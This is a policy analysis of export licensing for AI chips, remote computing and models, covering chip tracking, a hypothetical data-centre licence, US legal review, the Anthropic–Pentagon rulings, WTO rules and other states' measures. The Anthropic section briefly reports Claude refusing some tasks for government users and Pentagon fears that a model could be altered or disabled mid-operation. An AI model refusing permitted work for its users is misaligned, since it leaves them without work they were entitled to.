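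The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

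The bill would only locate chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Revoking that licence could stop chips a customer had already installed, which ordinary export controls cannot do. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a device built for a similar purpose, with an added security chip that would act if the main chip left its authorised region.

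### What inspectors can find

The timing method does not work on a chip that is in a box or in a data centre without an outside connection, so someone may have to inspect it in person. Inspections can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

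An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 200 chips out of 20,000 are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a large diversion from one site, but a poor way to detect the loss of a few servers' worth of chips.

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace about 0.45% of such chips every year. That is true if BIS spreads its requests over chips worldwide, but a single site with 20,000 chips normally replaces about 90 a year, so asking it for 300 would more than quadruple removals.

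### A licence for 20,000 chips

Consider a hypothetical Malaysian company that wants to install 20,000 H100s. It plans to rent 4,000 to a Malaysian bank, 8,000 to a Japanese carmaker and 8,000 to an Indian AI developer. BIS licenses the exporter, and the operator accepts the following conditions in writing before the first delivery:

1. The operator identifies every customer, its ultimate parent and anyone who owns 10% or more. Customers must tell the operator when they agree to a change of ownership.
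2. No customer may use more than its approved number of chips at once. D:5 companies may use none without separate permission.
3. Customers may not sublet chips unless BIS has approved the person who will use them.
4. Every working chip answers a location check once a day. The operator records the serial number of any chip it removes, and explains missing chips within 48 hours.
5. The operator restricts and records staff access to customers' weights. Customers may not transfer weights trained on the chips to D:5 companies without permission, and selling the company that owns the weights counts as a transfer.
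6. Every three months, the operator reports each customer's chip-hours and its highest number of chips in use. It does not report what the customers calculated.
7. An auditor whom BIS accepts visits once a year with notice and once without. The auditor compares the reports with bills, power use and a sample of 300 chips.
8. The exporter delivers 5,000 chips at a time, and each batch has to wait until the auditor has found the previous one. The licence lasts three years, and the operator applies for renewal six months before it ends.

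The Indian developer could use about 17.3 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At 40% utilisation, that would amount to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than outsiders estimate for GPT-4's training. At 20%, it would be half as much. BIS would learn that the developer could have trained a large model, but not whether it had. To find out, BIS could ask the developer or have the auditor look at how the chips were connected.

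A broken chip should not endanger the whole licence. BIS would respond in stages:

| Stage | What could lead to it | What happens | How the operator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A late report or ten unexplained missing chips | BIS describes the problem in writing | Correct it within 14 days |
| Suspension | An ignored warning, a refused audit or an unapproved customer | Deliveries stop, and the operator takes no new customers and disconnects any unapproved one | Pass an audit within 60 days |
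| Revocation | Deliberately false records, chips moved abroad or a failed suspension | Deliveries end, customers have 30 days to leave, and the operator may not move the chips without permission | Make a new application |

Approved customers keep their service during a suspension. Otherwise a dispute over the operator's paperwork could shut down the Malaysian bank.

### Three difficult cases

**A D:5 company buys the Indian developer.** A Chinese group agrees to buy the whole developer and expects to complete the purchase in four months. The developer's 8,000 chips total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold in the November rule. The developer will become a D:5 company when the purchase is completed, under the ultimate-parent test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 guidance, even if it keeps its name, staff and Indian headquarters.

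The four months give BIS time to decide whether to permit the rental. If it refuses, the operator disconnects the developer on the day the sale completes. The weights are harder to control because the developer probably has copies in India. The condition on transfers gives BIS a reason to object before the sale, but if the developer ignores the condition, BIS cannot get the copies back. If the Chinese group bought only 40%, it might not count as the ultimate parent, but BIS would still see the new owner in the customer register.

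**The operator refuses an audit.** It argues that the auditor would see the Japanese carmaker's confidential designs. The auditor can count chips and compare bills without seeing them, so BIS offers a different auditor and lets staff cover customers' screens. If the operator still refuses, BIS suspends the licence. Refusing the audit is itself a breach, so BIS does not have to prove that the operator was hiding anything.

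Suspending a licence would worry an operator still waiting for 15,000 chips much more than one that had already received them all. BIS could threaten to withhold renewal, spare parts and future chips from the second operator, but one that planned to sell the data centre next year might accept the loss. BIS would also need auditors it trusted, and it currently has no scheme to accredit them.

If Malaysia's government demands that local firms pay the same prices and have the same chance to rent computing as foreign ones, the operator can agree. A Malaysian hospital would go through the same customer checks as the carmaker, but BIS would have to approve any change to the other customers' limits.

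If Malaysia also forbade the operator to reject companies because of their foreign parents, a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary could demand chips that the licence did not allow the operator to provide. Revoking the licence would punish the operator for a dispute it could not settle. BIS should instead suspend new deliveries and leave existing customers connected while the governments negotiate. The governments would do better to settle the question before the first chips arrive, while Malaysia can still refuse the terms and BIS can still refuse the licence.

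### Privacy, trade secrets and small providers

Opponents worry that location checks could become surveillance. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that the bill could lead to checks on what customers' chips are doing, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as tracking-free. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that smugglers could fool location checks, and compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected communications.

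The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a device that disables chips outside an approved area. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time the chip takes to respond, so it reveals nothing about the customer's work. But it requires extra software on valuable machines, and attackers might find a flaw in that software. Nvidia plans to publish its location software, which would let outside researchers look for flaws.

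Some checks can be useful even though smugglers could fool them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

Customer lists and usage reports raise a stronger privacy objection. BIS, or anyone who stole its files, could learn from them that a carmaker had tripled its computing before announcing a new product. Quarterly totals reveal less than daily logs, and the auditor can keep the detailed records. But BIS needs the names of large customers, because it may know something about one of them that neither the operator nor the auditor does. A government that licenses foreign data centres will therefore learn some commercial secrets, and should limit who can read the reports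 and what those readers may use them for.

Audits and customer checks would take a larger share of revenue from small providers. An operator that rents out 20,000 chips continuously at $2 an hour each earns about $350 million a year, so spending $300,000 on these checks would take less than 0.1% of its revenue. A provider with 200 chips would earn $3.5 million and spend almost 9% of it on the same checks. The smaller provider could reduce this cost by using a video inspection instead of a visit and reporting only customers who rented more than a set number of chips.

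Lighter rules would make it easier for an evader to spread its rentals over many small providers. An agency could prevent this without auditing all of them by having every provider submit the names and chip counts of its larger customers to one shared register. It would then only need to investigate customers whose rentals added up to a large total, though a customer using 20 unconnected shell companies would still escape notice.

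## What legal limits apply to refusing or revoking a licence?

In the United States, a company that loses a cable licence on security grounds can demand a hearing, and can probably ask a court whether the evidence supports the decision. A company that loses an export licence usually can't do either, because Congress has kept most export-control decisions out of the courts. International law also gives cable owners and cloud companies some protection, but they generally have to rely on a government to enforce it.

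### Hearings for cables, letters for exports

The U.S. Code requires a hearing before officials can refuse or revoke a cable licence on any ground, so a company can demand one whether officials suspect it of spying or only want its government to grant landing rights for cables.

Export law gives applicants much less protection. The U.S. Code leaves the licensing procedure to the Commerce Secretary. Under its own regulations, BIS tells an applicant when it plans to refuse a licence and allows 20 days for a reply. But BIS can also use an is-informed letter to impose an immediate licence requirement on something that previously needed no licence. It may give this notice orally, as long as it follows up in writing within two working days.

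| | Cable licence | Export licence | Is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to respond first | Notice and a hearing, which may be in writing | 20 days before a refusal, but none before most revocations | None |
| Publication | The FCC publishes its orders | BIS keeps most decisions confidential | BIS sends the letter only to the company |
| Appeal within the agency | To the FCC's commissioners | To a senior Commerce Department official | Probably the same |
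| Review by a court | Probably of the evidence as well as the law, as in the China Telecom case | Very limited | Very limited |

Urgency justifies some of this difference. A cable stays in place while the FCC holds a hearing, but if BIS learns on Monday that a dealer will ship 5,000 chips to a front company on Tuesday, the chips could leave before a hearing was over. That justifies BIS acting first, but it doesn't explain why the dealer should have no right to a hearing afterwards.

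### What companies can still argue under ECRA

Most of the difference comes from one sentence of ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), which exempts BIS's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. This has three main effects:

- BIS can put a rule into force without first asking for public comments.
- Licence holders lose the Act's general right to written notice and a chance to comply before revocation.
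- Companies cannot use the Act to ask a court to overturn a decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

ECRA makes an exception for penalties, requiring BIS to offer a hearing before it fines a company for a violation or revokes its licence as a punishment. An exporter that BIS accuses of lying therefore has more protection than an honest one that loses its licence because American policy towards its customer's country has changed.

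Congress had used almost the same exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979. According to the National Academies, that was the only major export-control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In the older version, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also stated that it intended the public to have a chance to comment on new controls where practicable. The corresponding section of ECRA has no such statement.

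A company can probably still argue that BIS violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for criticising the government. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims, and ECRA's exemption does not mention them.

A company can also argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers, but this is very hard to prove. In 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list anyone for human-rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found this argument unlikely to succeed, because the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

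This affects the dispute over whether BIS can license remote computing. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means in an ordinary case against an agency, but under ECRA a data-centre operator might convince them that BIS had misread the law and still lose because the mistake was not obvious enough.

Anthropic might have had a better argument against the June letter, which rested partly on section 4817 of ECRA. That section lets BIS impose controls by letter on emerging technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. If the government had not first put hosted models through that process, it arguably skipped a step that Congress expressly required.

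### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

No court has ruled on export controls that restrict access to an AI model. The closest evidence is two conflicting 2026 rulings on procurement, which concerns what the government buys rather than what a company may sell to others. The rulings show how differently judges can treat the same national security claim.

In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to designations under one of these laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

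Anthropic won the first on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she also examined whether officials had acted as if they believed the threat was real.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. Its author feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government was offering no evidence that the company could access a model already in use. A few days before the first measures, Hegseth had suggested forcing Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, a senior official told the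 company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified reasons and let the company respond before designating it. An emergency could have justified acting first, but the government had not shown one. She relied partly on an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit applied the same notice requirement to the Pentagon's labelling of Hesai as a "Chinese military company".

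Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), when two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the second designation on 25 September. The outcomes differed partly because the laws differ. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the law in Lin's case covers only an "adversary" who might subvert a system, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

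The courts disagreed on the constitutional questions. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also held that Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon promptly told the company its decision and reasons and gave it a chance to respond (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

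The D.C. Circuit also required much less evidence of danger. It cited Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users and a dispute over an overseas military operation that had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

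The majority's view makes sense for a military buyer, since a missile-defence failure is just as dangerous when the vendor meant well. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a contract term officials disliked. According to National Law Review, even a supplier able to cut off customers who don't pay might qualify.

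The judges had already shown some caution about intervening when they refused to suspend the designation in April. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) also criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.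 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects it to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Only some of this reasoning could apply to an export licence. Anthropic's arguments about the wording of the procurement laws would be irrelevant, and ECRA would block most arguments about weak evidence. The constitutional claims, on which the two courts disagreed, would remain. The government would also find it harder to use the explanation that convinced the D.C. Circuit. A buyer can reject a supplier over contract terms, but the June letter stopped Anthropic from serving other people, and no contract with the government was at stake.

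### Code, weights and answers as speech

A company could also argue that a licence requirement restricts speech. If people need official permission to publish or send something, American courts call the requirement a prior restraint. They usually insist on safeguards such as a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, neither of which ECRA guarantees.

This argument had some success in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that source code was protected speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that officials had too much discretion over licences. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules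 and those judges never ruled. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, treated source code as protected speech.

This reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, because people don't read those billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. A model's answers look much more like speech, because people read them and the developer's training choices influence them. But the law is unsettled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

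The government's best reply is that it regulates what the output does. Attack code can break into a power company's computers whether or not anyone reads it. In 2001 an appeals court in New York used similar reasoning when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech.

This reply is convincing for attack code, but not for a summary of a court judgment. A rule requiring a licence for particular dangerous outputs would therefore be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that stopped a model from answering at all.

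### What customers and foreign users can claim

Customers hold no licence themselves, which weakens their legal position even when their losses are large. An American company that lost access to Fable 5 could probably show that the government had injured it, since Anthropic disabled the model because of the letter. It would have more trouble claiming a right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped certifying a nursing home for public funding. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, even though they might have to move, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Legion withdrew its suit before a judge could consider how far this reasoning applies to AI customers.

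Foreign users have weaker constitutional grounds for challenging a refusal or revocation. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Lin noted that some foreign targets of a supply-chain designation lack due-process rights. A dentist in Norway who lost access to a model would therefore have little basis for a constitutional claim. A foreign company with property or substantial business in the United States can have a stronger one.

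A Malaysian data-centre operator could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, as Changji Esquel did, but this would be just as hard to prove. Otherwise, the operator would have to persuade its own government to complain.

### What the WTO rules promise

Governments can bring complaints under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services, which requires members, with some exceptions, to treat service companies from all other members equally. Members are required to open a market to foreign companies only if they have promised to.

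Under the agreement's telecommunications annex, a member that has opened its market for a service must let foreign suppliers of that service use its public telecom networks on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, including to move data across borders. For example, if Japan has promised to let foreign companies sell data processing, a Malaysian cloud company must be able to lease a line there. But the annex does not require anyone to rent chips to that company or give it access to a model.

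Export controls on chips come under a separate agreement on goods, which generally forbids members to restrict exports through licences. Both agreements have a security exception in almost the same words.

Article XIV *bis* of the General Agreement on Trade in Services lets a member do what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. These include services that supply a military establishment, matters involving nuclear materials, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The last is the most likely justification for a broad control on AI.

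The United States has argued that each member can decide for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. The case concerned the goods agreement, but the reasoning would probably apply to services as well. The panel required four things:

1. There had to be a war or emergency, which the panel would judge for itself. An emergency could include armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability.
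2. Russia had to have taken the measures during that emergency.
3. It had to explain which essential security interests it was protecting. A state has to explain more when the emergency looks less like a war.
4. The measures had to have a plausible connection to those interests.

Beyond that, Russia could decide what was necessary, and it won.

The United States might find it harder to show that a control on AI meets the first requirement. In 2022 another panel considered an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as coming from China, and found that relations had not reached the near-breakdown that would count as an emergency. The United States could point to more serious threats from advanced AI, but its willingness to license H200 sales to China would make a near-breakdown harder to prove.

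Even if another government won such a case, it might gain little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did in the Hong Kong case.

### Laying a cable and landing it

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives every state the right to lay cables on the bed of the high seas and on other countries' continental shelves. The coastal state may take reasonable measures to explore the shelf and use its natural resources, but it cannot refuse permission simply because it objects to the cable's owner. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation and cables as customary law.

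The coastal state has much more power near the shore, where it has sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. The convention also preserves its right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. Western Union relied on a similar boundary off Miami Beach in 1920.

A state can therefore refuse to let a cable land, but it generally cannot stop the cable from passing further offshore on its way to a neighbour. These rules do not help someone who wants to rent chips or use a model at the other end.

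### A service between two other countries

The November rule on remote computing is open to a different objection, which concerns jurisdiction. Under international law, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. More controversially, some states also regulate foreign conduct that seriously affects them or threatens their security. When a Malaysian company rents out machines in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, the only American connection is the chips.

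European governments objected to a similar claim in 1982, when the United States tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin did not give the United States authority over whoever controlled them abroad. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company to deliver its equipment. The United States withdrew the restrictions that November.

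The United States can answer that nobody has to buy American chips, and that a buyer who knows about the restrictions accepts them. This argument is reasonable when the supplier explains the rules before the sale. It is less persuasive for an operator that bought its chips in 2024, when BIS still publicly advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Malaysia also has not agreed to let the US government decide which customers Malaysian companies may serve.

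An American judge would probably give this objection little weight, because Congress expressly applied ECRA to transfers in foreign countries. The operator would do better to argue that a rental is not a transfer.

### Three refusals compared

If the FCC discovered that a cable owner's staff had been copying traffic for a foreign intelligence service, it could notify the company, give it a chance to answer and then revoke its licence. An American court would very likely uphold the revocation, and the law of the sea would not prevent it. The outcome at the WTO is less certain, since even proven spying may not amount to an emergency. If BIS had similar evidence about a chip buyer, it could revoke the exporter's licence without a hearing, and a court would probably never examine the evidence.

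Suppose the United States has no security concern but refuses the licence because the owner's government keeps American cable companies out. The 1921 Act allows this after notice and a hearing. Refusing to license chips for the same reason would be harder to defend under ECRA, although ECRA gives BIS considerable discretion by permitting controls that serve foreign policy. If the other country belongs to the WTO, both refusals would probably violate the rule on equal treatment, and the security exception would not apply. If the other government has broken its WTO commitments, the United States should instead bring a complaint, because WTO members have agreed not to punish each other's violations on their own.

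Finally, suppose the United States requires a licence before any foreign person can use a particular model, including people in allied countries. BIS would have to show that using a model is an export, and the developer could claim that the rule restricts its speech. At the WTO, the United States might argue that Chinese military intelligence could get access through a Norwegian account. A panel that accepted there was an emergency in relations with China might find this plausible enough, but less so if the account belonged to a Norwegian ministry whose staff the provider had already checked. Norway could bring the complaint, but it would probably restore its users' access sooner by negotiating an exemption.

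## What do states outside the United States do?

The United States can license a data centre in Malaysia because American companies design the chips inside it. Other governments have to use other things they control. China has models that people abroad want, and in October 2026 it proposed export licences for the most advanced ones. Malaysia, Singapore and other host states control the sites, the electricity and the customs posts. European countries are mainly customers, although the Netherlands can refuse to export machines that make advanced chips.

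### China's draft licences for AI models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue is separate from the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military goods and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The government added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

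On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them about AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The banned group includes models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The restricted group includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any large model that meets one of three tests:

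- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or something similar.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, which matches the one in the American rule of January 2025. The largest had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Four had at least 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could avoid that test by making its next model slightly smaller. The ranking test is harder to avoid or predict, because the ministries did not say whose rankings count, and a model might qualify by doing well on one narrow measure.

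The ministries also had to decide what counts as exporting a model. The Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, which appear in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), turn on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that meets one of the tests, the proposal would work like this:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
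| Answers a Brazilian customer's requests over the internet | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud in Singapore | A licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives a Malaysian bank a copy for the bank's own servers | An ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | An automatic licence |

This is close to the opposite of the American letter to Anthropic in June, which required a licence for foreigners to use a model that stayed on its provider's machines. It is also milder than what Chinese officials had been considering. In July, the Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to both closed and open-weight models, according to Reuters reporting in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

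The treatment of published weights seems odd if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities in the country. The Malaysian bank would need an ordinary licence for its private copy, but could download the same weights freely once the developer published them. ChinaTalk considers the controls on large models mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and that aim fits the difference in treatment better. The government would still learn of a release in advance through the automatic licence, and officials could later make approval less automatic.

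The catalogue was still a draft on 17 November, when Jincheng Tongda & Neal published their guide. But part of the announcement took effect on 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) therefore advises companies to check which rights they can lawfully deliver, and when.

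Companies must also register if a foreign buyer takes over the owner of a listed technology in China. ChinaTalk traces this rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, they could treat a similar purchase as an export that needs a licence.

Chinese companies could still use computing abroad under the draft. Companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas would get automatic licences for the technology they send there. A developer that puts a restricted model on rented machines in Malaysia might need an ordinary licence, because the ministry's example of a lower-risk deployment is a cloud that the Chinese company owns.

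### Cables in waters that China claims

Under regulations from 1989, foreign companies need China's permission to lay a cable in its territorial sea, and its consent to the cable's route across its continental shelf. The Law of the Sea convention requires a coastal state's consent to the route of a pipeline on its shelf, but that provision does not mention cables, so China's rule goes further than the convention's text.

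The difference matters most in the South China Sea, where China claims far more than its neighbours accept. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that slow Chinese approvals were delaying cables there, and that companies had begun planning routes around the area. A state can apparently influence a cable that never lands on its shore if the owners don't want to lay it without permission.

In August 2026 China also announced five measures in retaliation for the FCC's restrictions on cables and other equipment and for an American import ban on 43 Chinese companies. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies trade controls, reports that China tightened export controls on parts for US-bound drones and put seven American companies on a sanctions list. China also suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies and opened a security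 investigation that may cover printers and copiers. None of these measures concerned cables, so a government that refuses a cable licence can't assume that any retaliation will fall on cable companies.

### Macron's warning and Europe's position

At a G7 summit lunch in June 2026 with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned about American control of AI. He said that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the ...", it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it. National Law Review, which reports the remark, connects it to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month.

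Macron's point about American companies has some support, because their customers have alternatives. Chinese models process about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. But OpenRouter is only one service, popular with developers, so its traffic is weak evidence of what a French bank or ministry uses. The alternatives are also rarely European. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the leading model from the French company Mistral is strong but not at the frontier.

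Mondaq (2026) reports that after the letter, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for users everywhere to say that it may collect information about their citizenship and nationality. This could help Anthropic block only certain foreigners next time, which would be better for Americans but wouldn't help French users.

The European Commission announced in April 2025 that it would propose a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and make secure European cloud services available for sensitive uses. The plan binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a law. Even then, switching to a European cloud company would protect customers from an American provider closing their accounts, but not from American licensing of the Nvidia chips in the European company's data centres.

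### Does European export law cover remote access?

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, making controlled software or technology available "in an electronic form" to someone outside the EU counts as an export, just as shipping it does. The United Kingdom kept similar wording when it left the EU. If model weights were on the control list, a French developer could need a licence to let a customer in Brazil download them.

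Renting out chips fits this definition poorly, for the same reason as in American law. Running a controlled program on a European server is a harder case, because a lawyer could argue either that the provider has made the program available or that it has made only the results available. The regulation also covers some technical assistance for military uses, so a government might be able to stop a European company from helping a foreign weapons laboratory train a model. That power would depend on what the customer was doing and would not amount to a general licensing requirement for cloud computing.

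European cable policy is mostly about preventing and repairing damage to cables. The EU's action plan of February 2025 calls for better monitoring, faster repairs and action against ships that cut cables, but it does not create an EU landing licence, and member states still decide which cables may come ashore. In the United Kingdom, a telecom cable that comes in from the continental shelf needs a marine licence for the stretch near the coast. Under the Marine and Coastal Access Act 2009, the licensing authority can attach conditions, but it has to grant the licence. It therefore could not use the licence to keep out a cable because of who owns it, as the FCC can with an American one.

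Both the EU and the United Kingdom have concentrated on equipment suppliers instead:

- In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, under which mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key equipment from suppliers that the EU lists as high-risk. The proposal would set the timetable for fixed networks, including undersea cables, later.
- A British law of 2021 already lets the government restrict high-risk suppliers in public telecom networks. Ministers have used it to order Huawei equipment out of 5G networks by the end of 2027.

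Removing a supplier's equipment can reduce the risk of spying or sabotage through the network, but it does not let a government see who is renting chips in a data centre or stop them.

### Malaysia: permits for chips that leave

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit when American high-performance AI chips leave the country or pass through it. The government introduced the rule under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, after allegations of smuggling. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* notes that companies need no licence to import the chips, and that data centres do not have to say who their users are. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

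The permit is a sensible measure against smuggling because customs officers can stop chips at a port, but it does not address renting, since rented chips stay where they are.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. This duty is not yet in force. Johari later said it would cover only chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Another ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

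A data centre full of Chinese-made chips might therefore have none to declare, so the duty would help American enforcement more than it would help Malaysia understand its own industry. Johari said American officials could ask his government to confirm what was in the country, but the government may struggle to check the figures itself. In The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the technology site Tom's Hardware argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many chips there are from power use alone, and notes that the minister did not mention serial numbers or inspections.

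Operators may not have the information about customers either. An analyst told The Straits Times that many have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the machines. Malaysia has nevertheless sided with Washington on the American rule. Two days after BIS released it, Johari told data centres to comply, while still asking American officials what it meant for services to third parties (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). A week later the second finance minister said "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

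### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The American licence requirement for chips going to five countries gives their governments a reason to cooperate. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), BIS will consider how well Brazil's export controls work and how much its authorities help with enforcement when it reviews an application for Brazil, so a Brazilian company's chances depend partly on what its government does.

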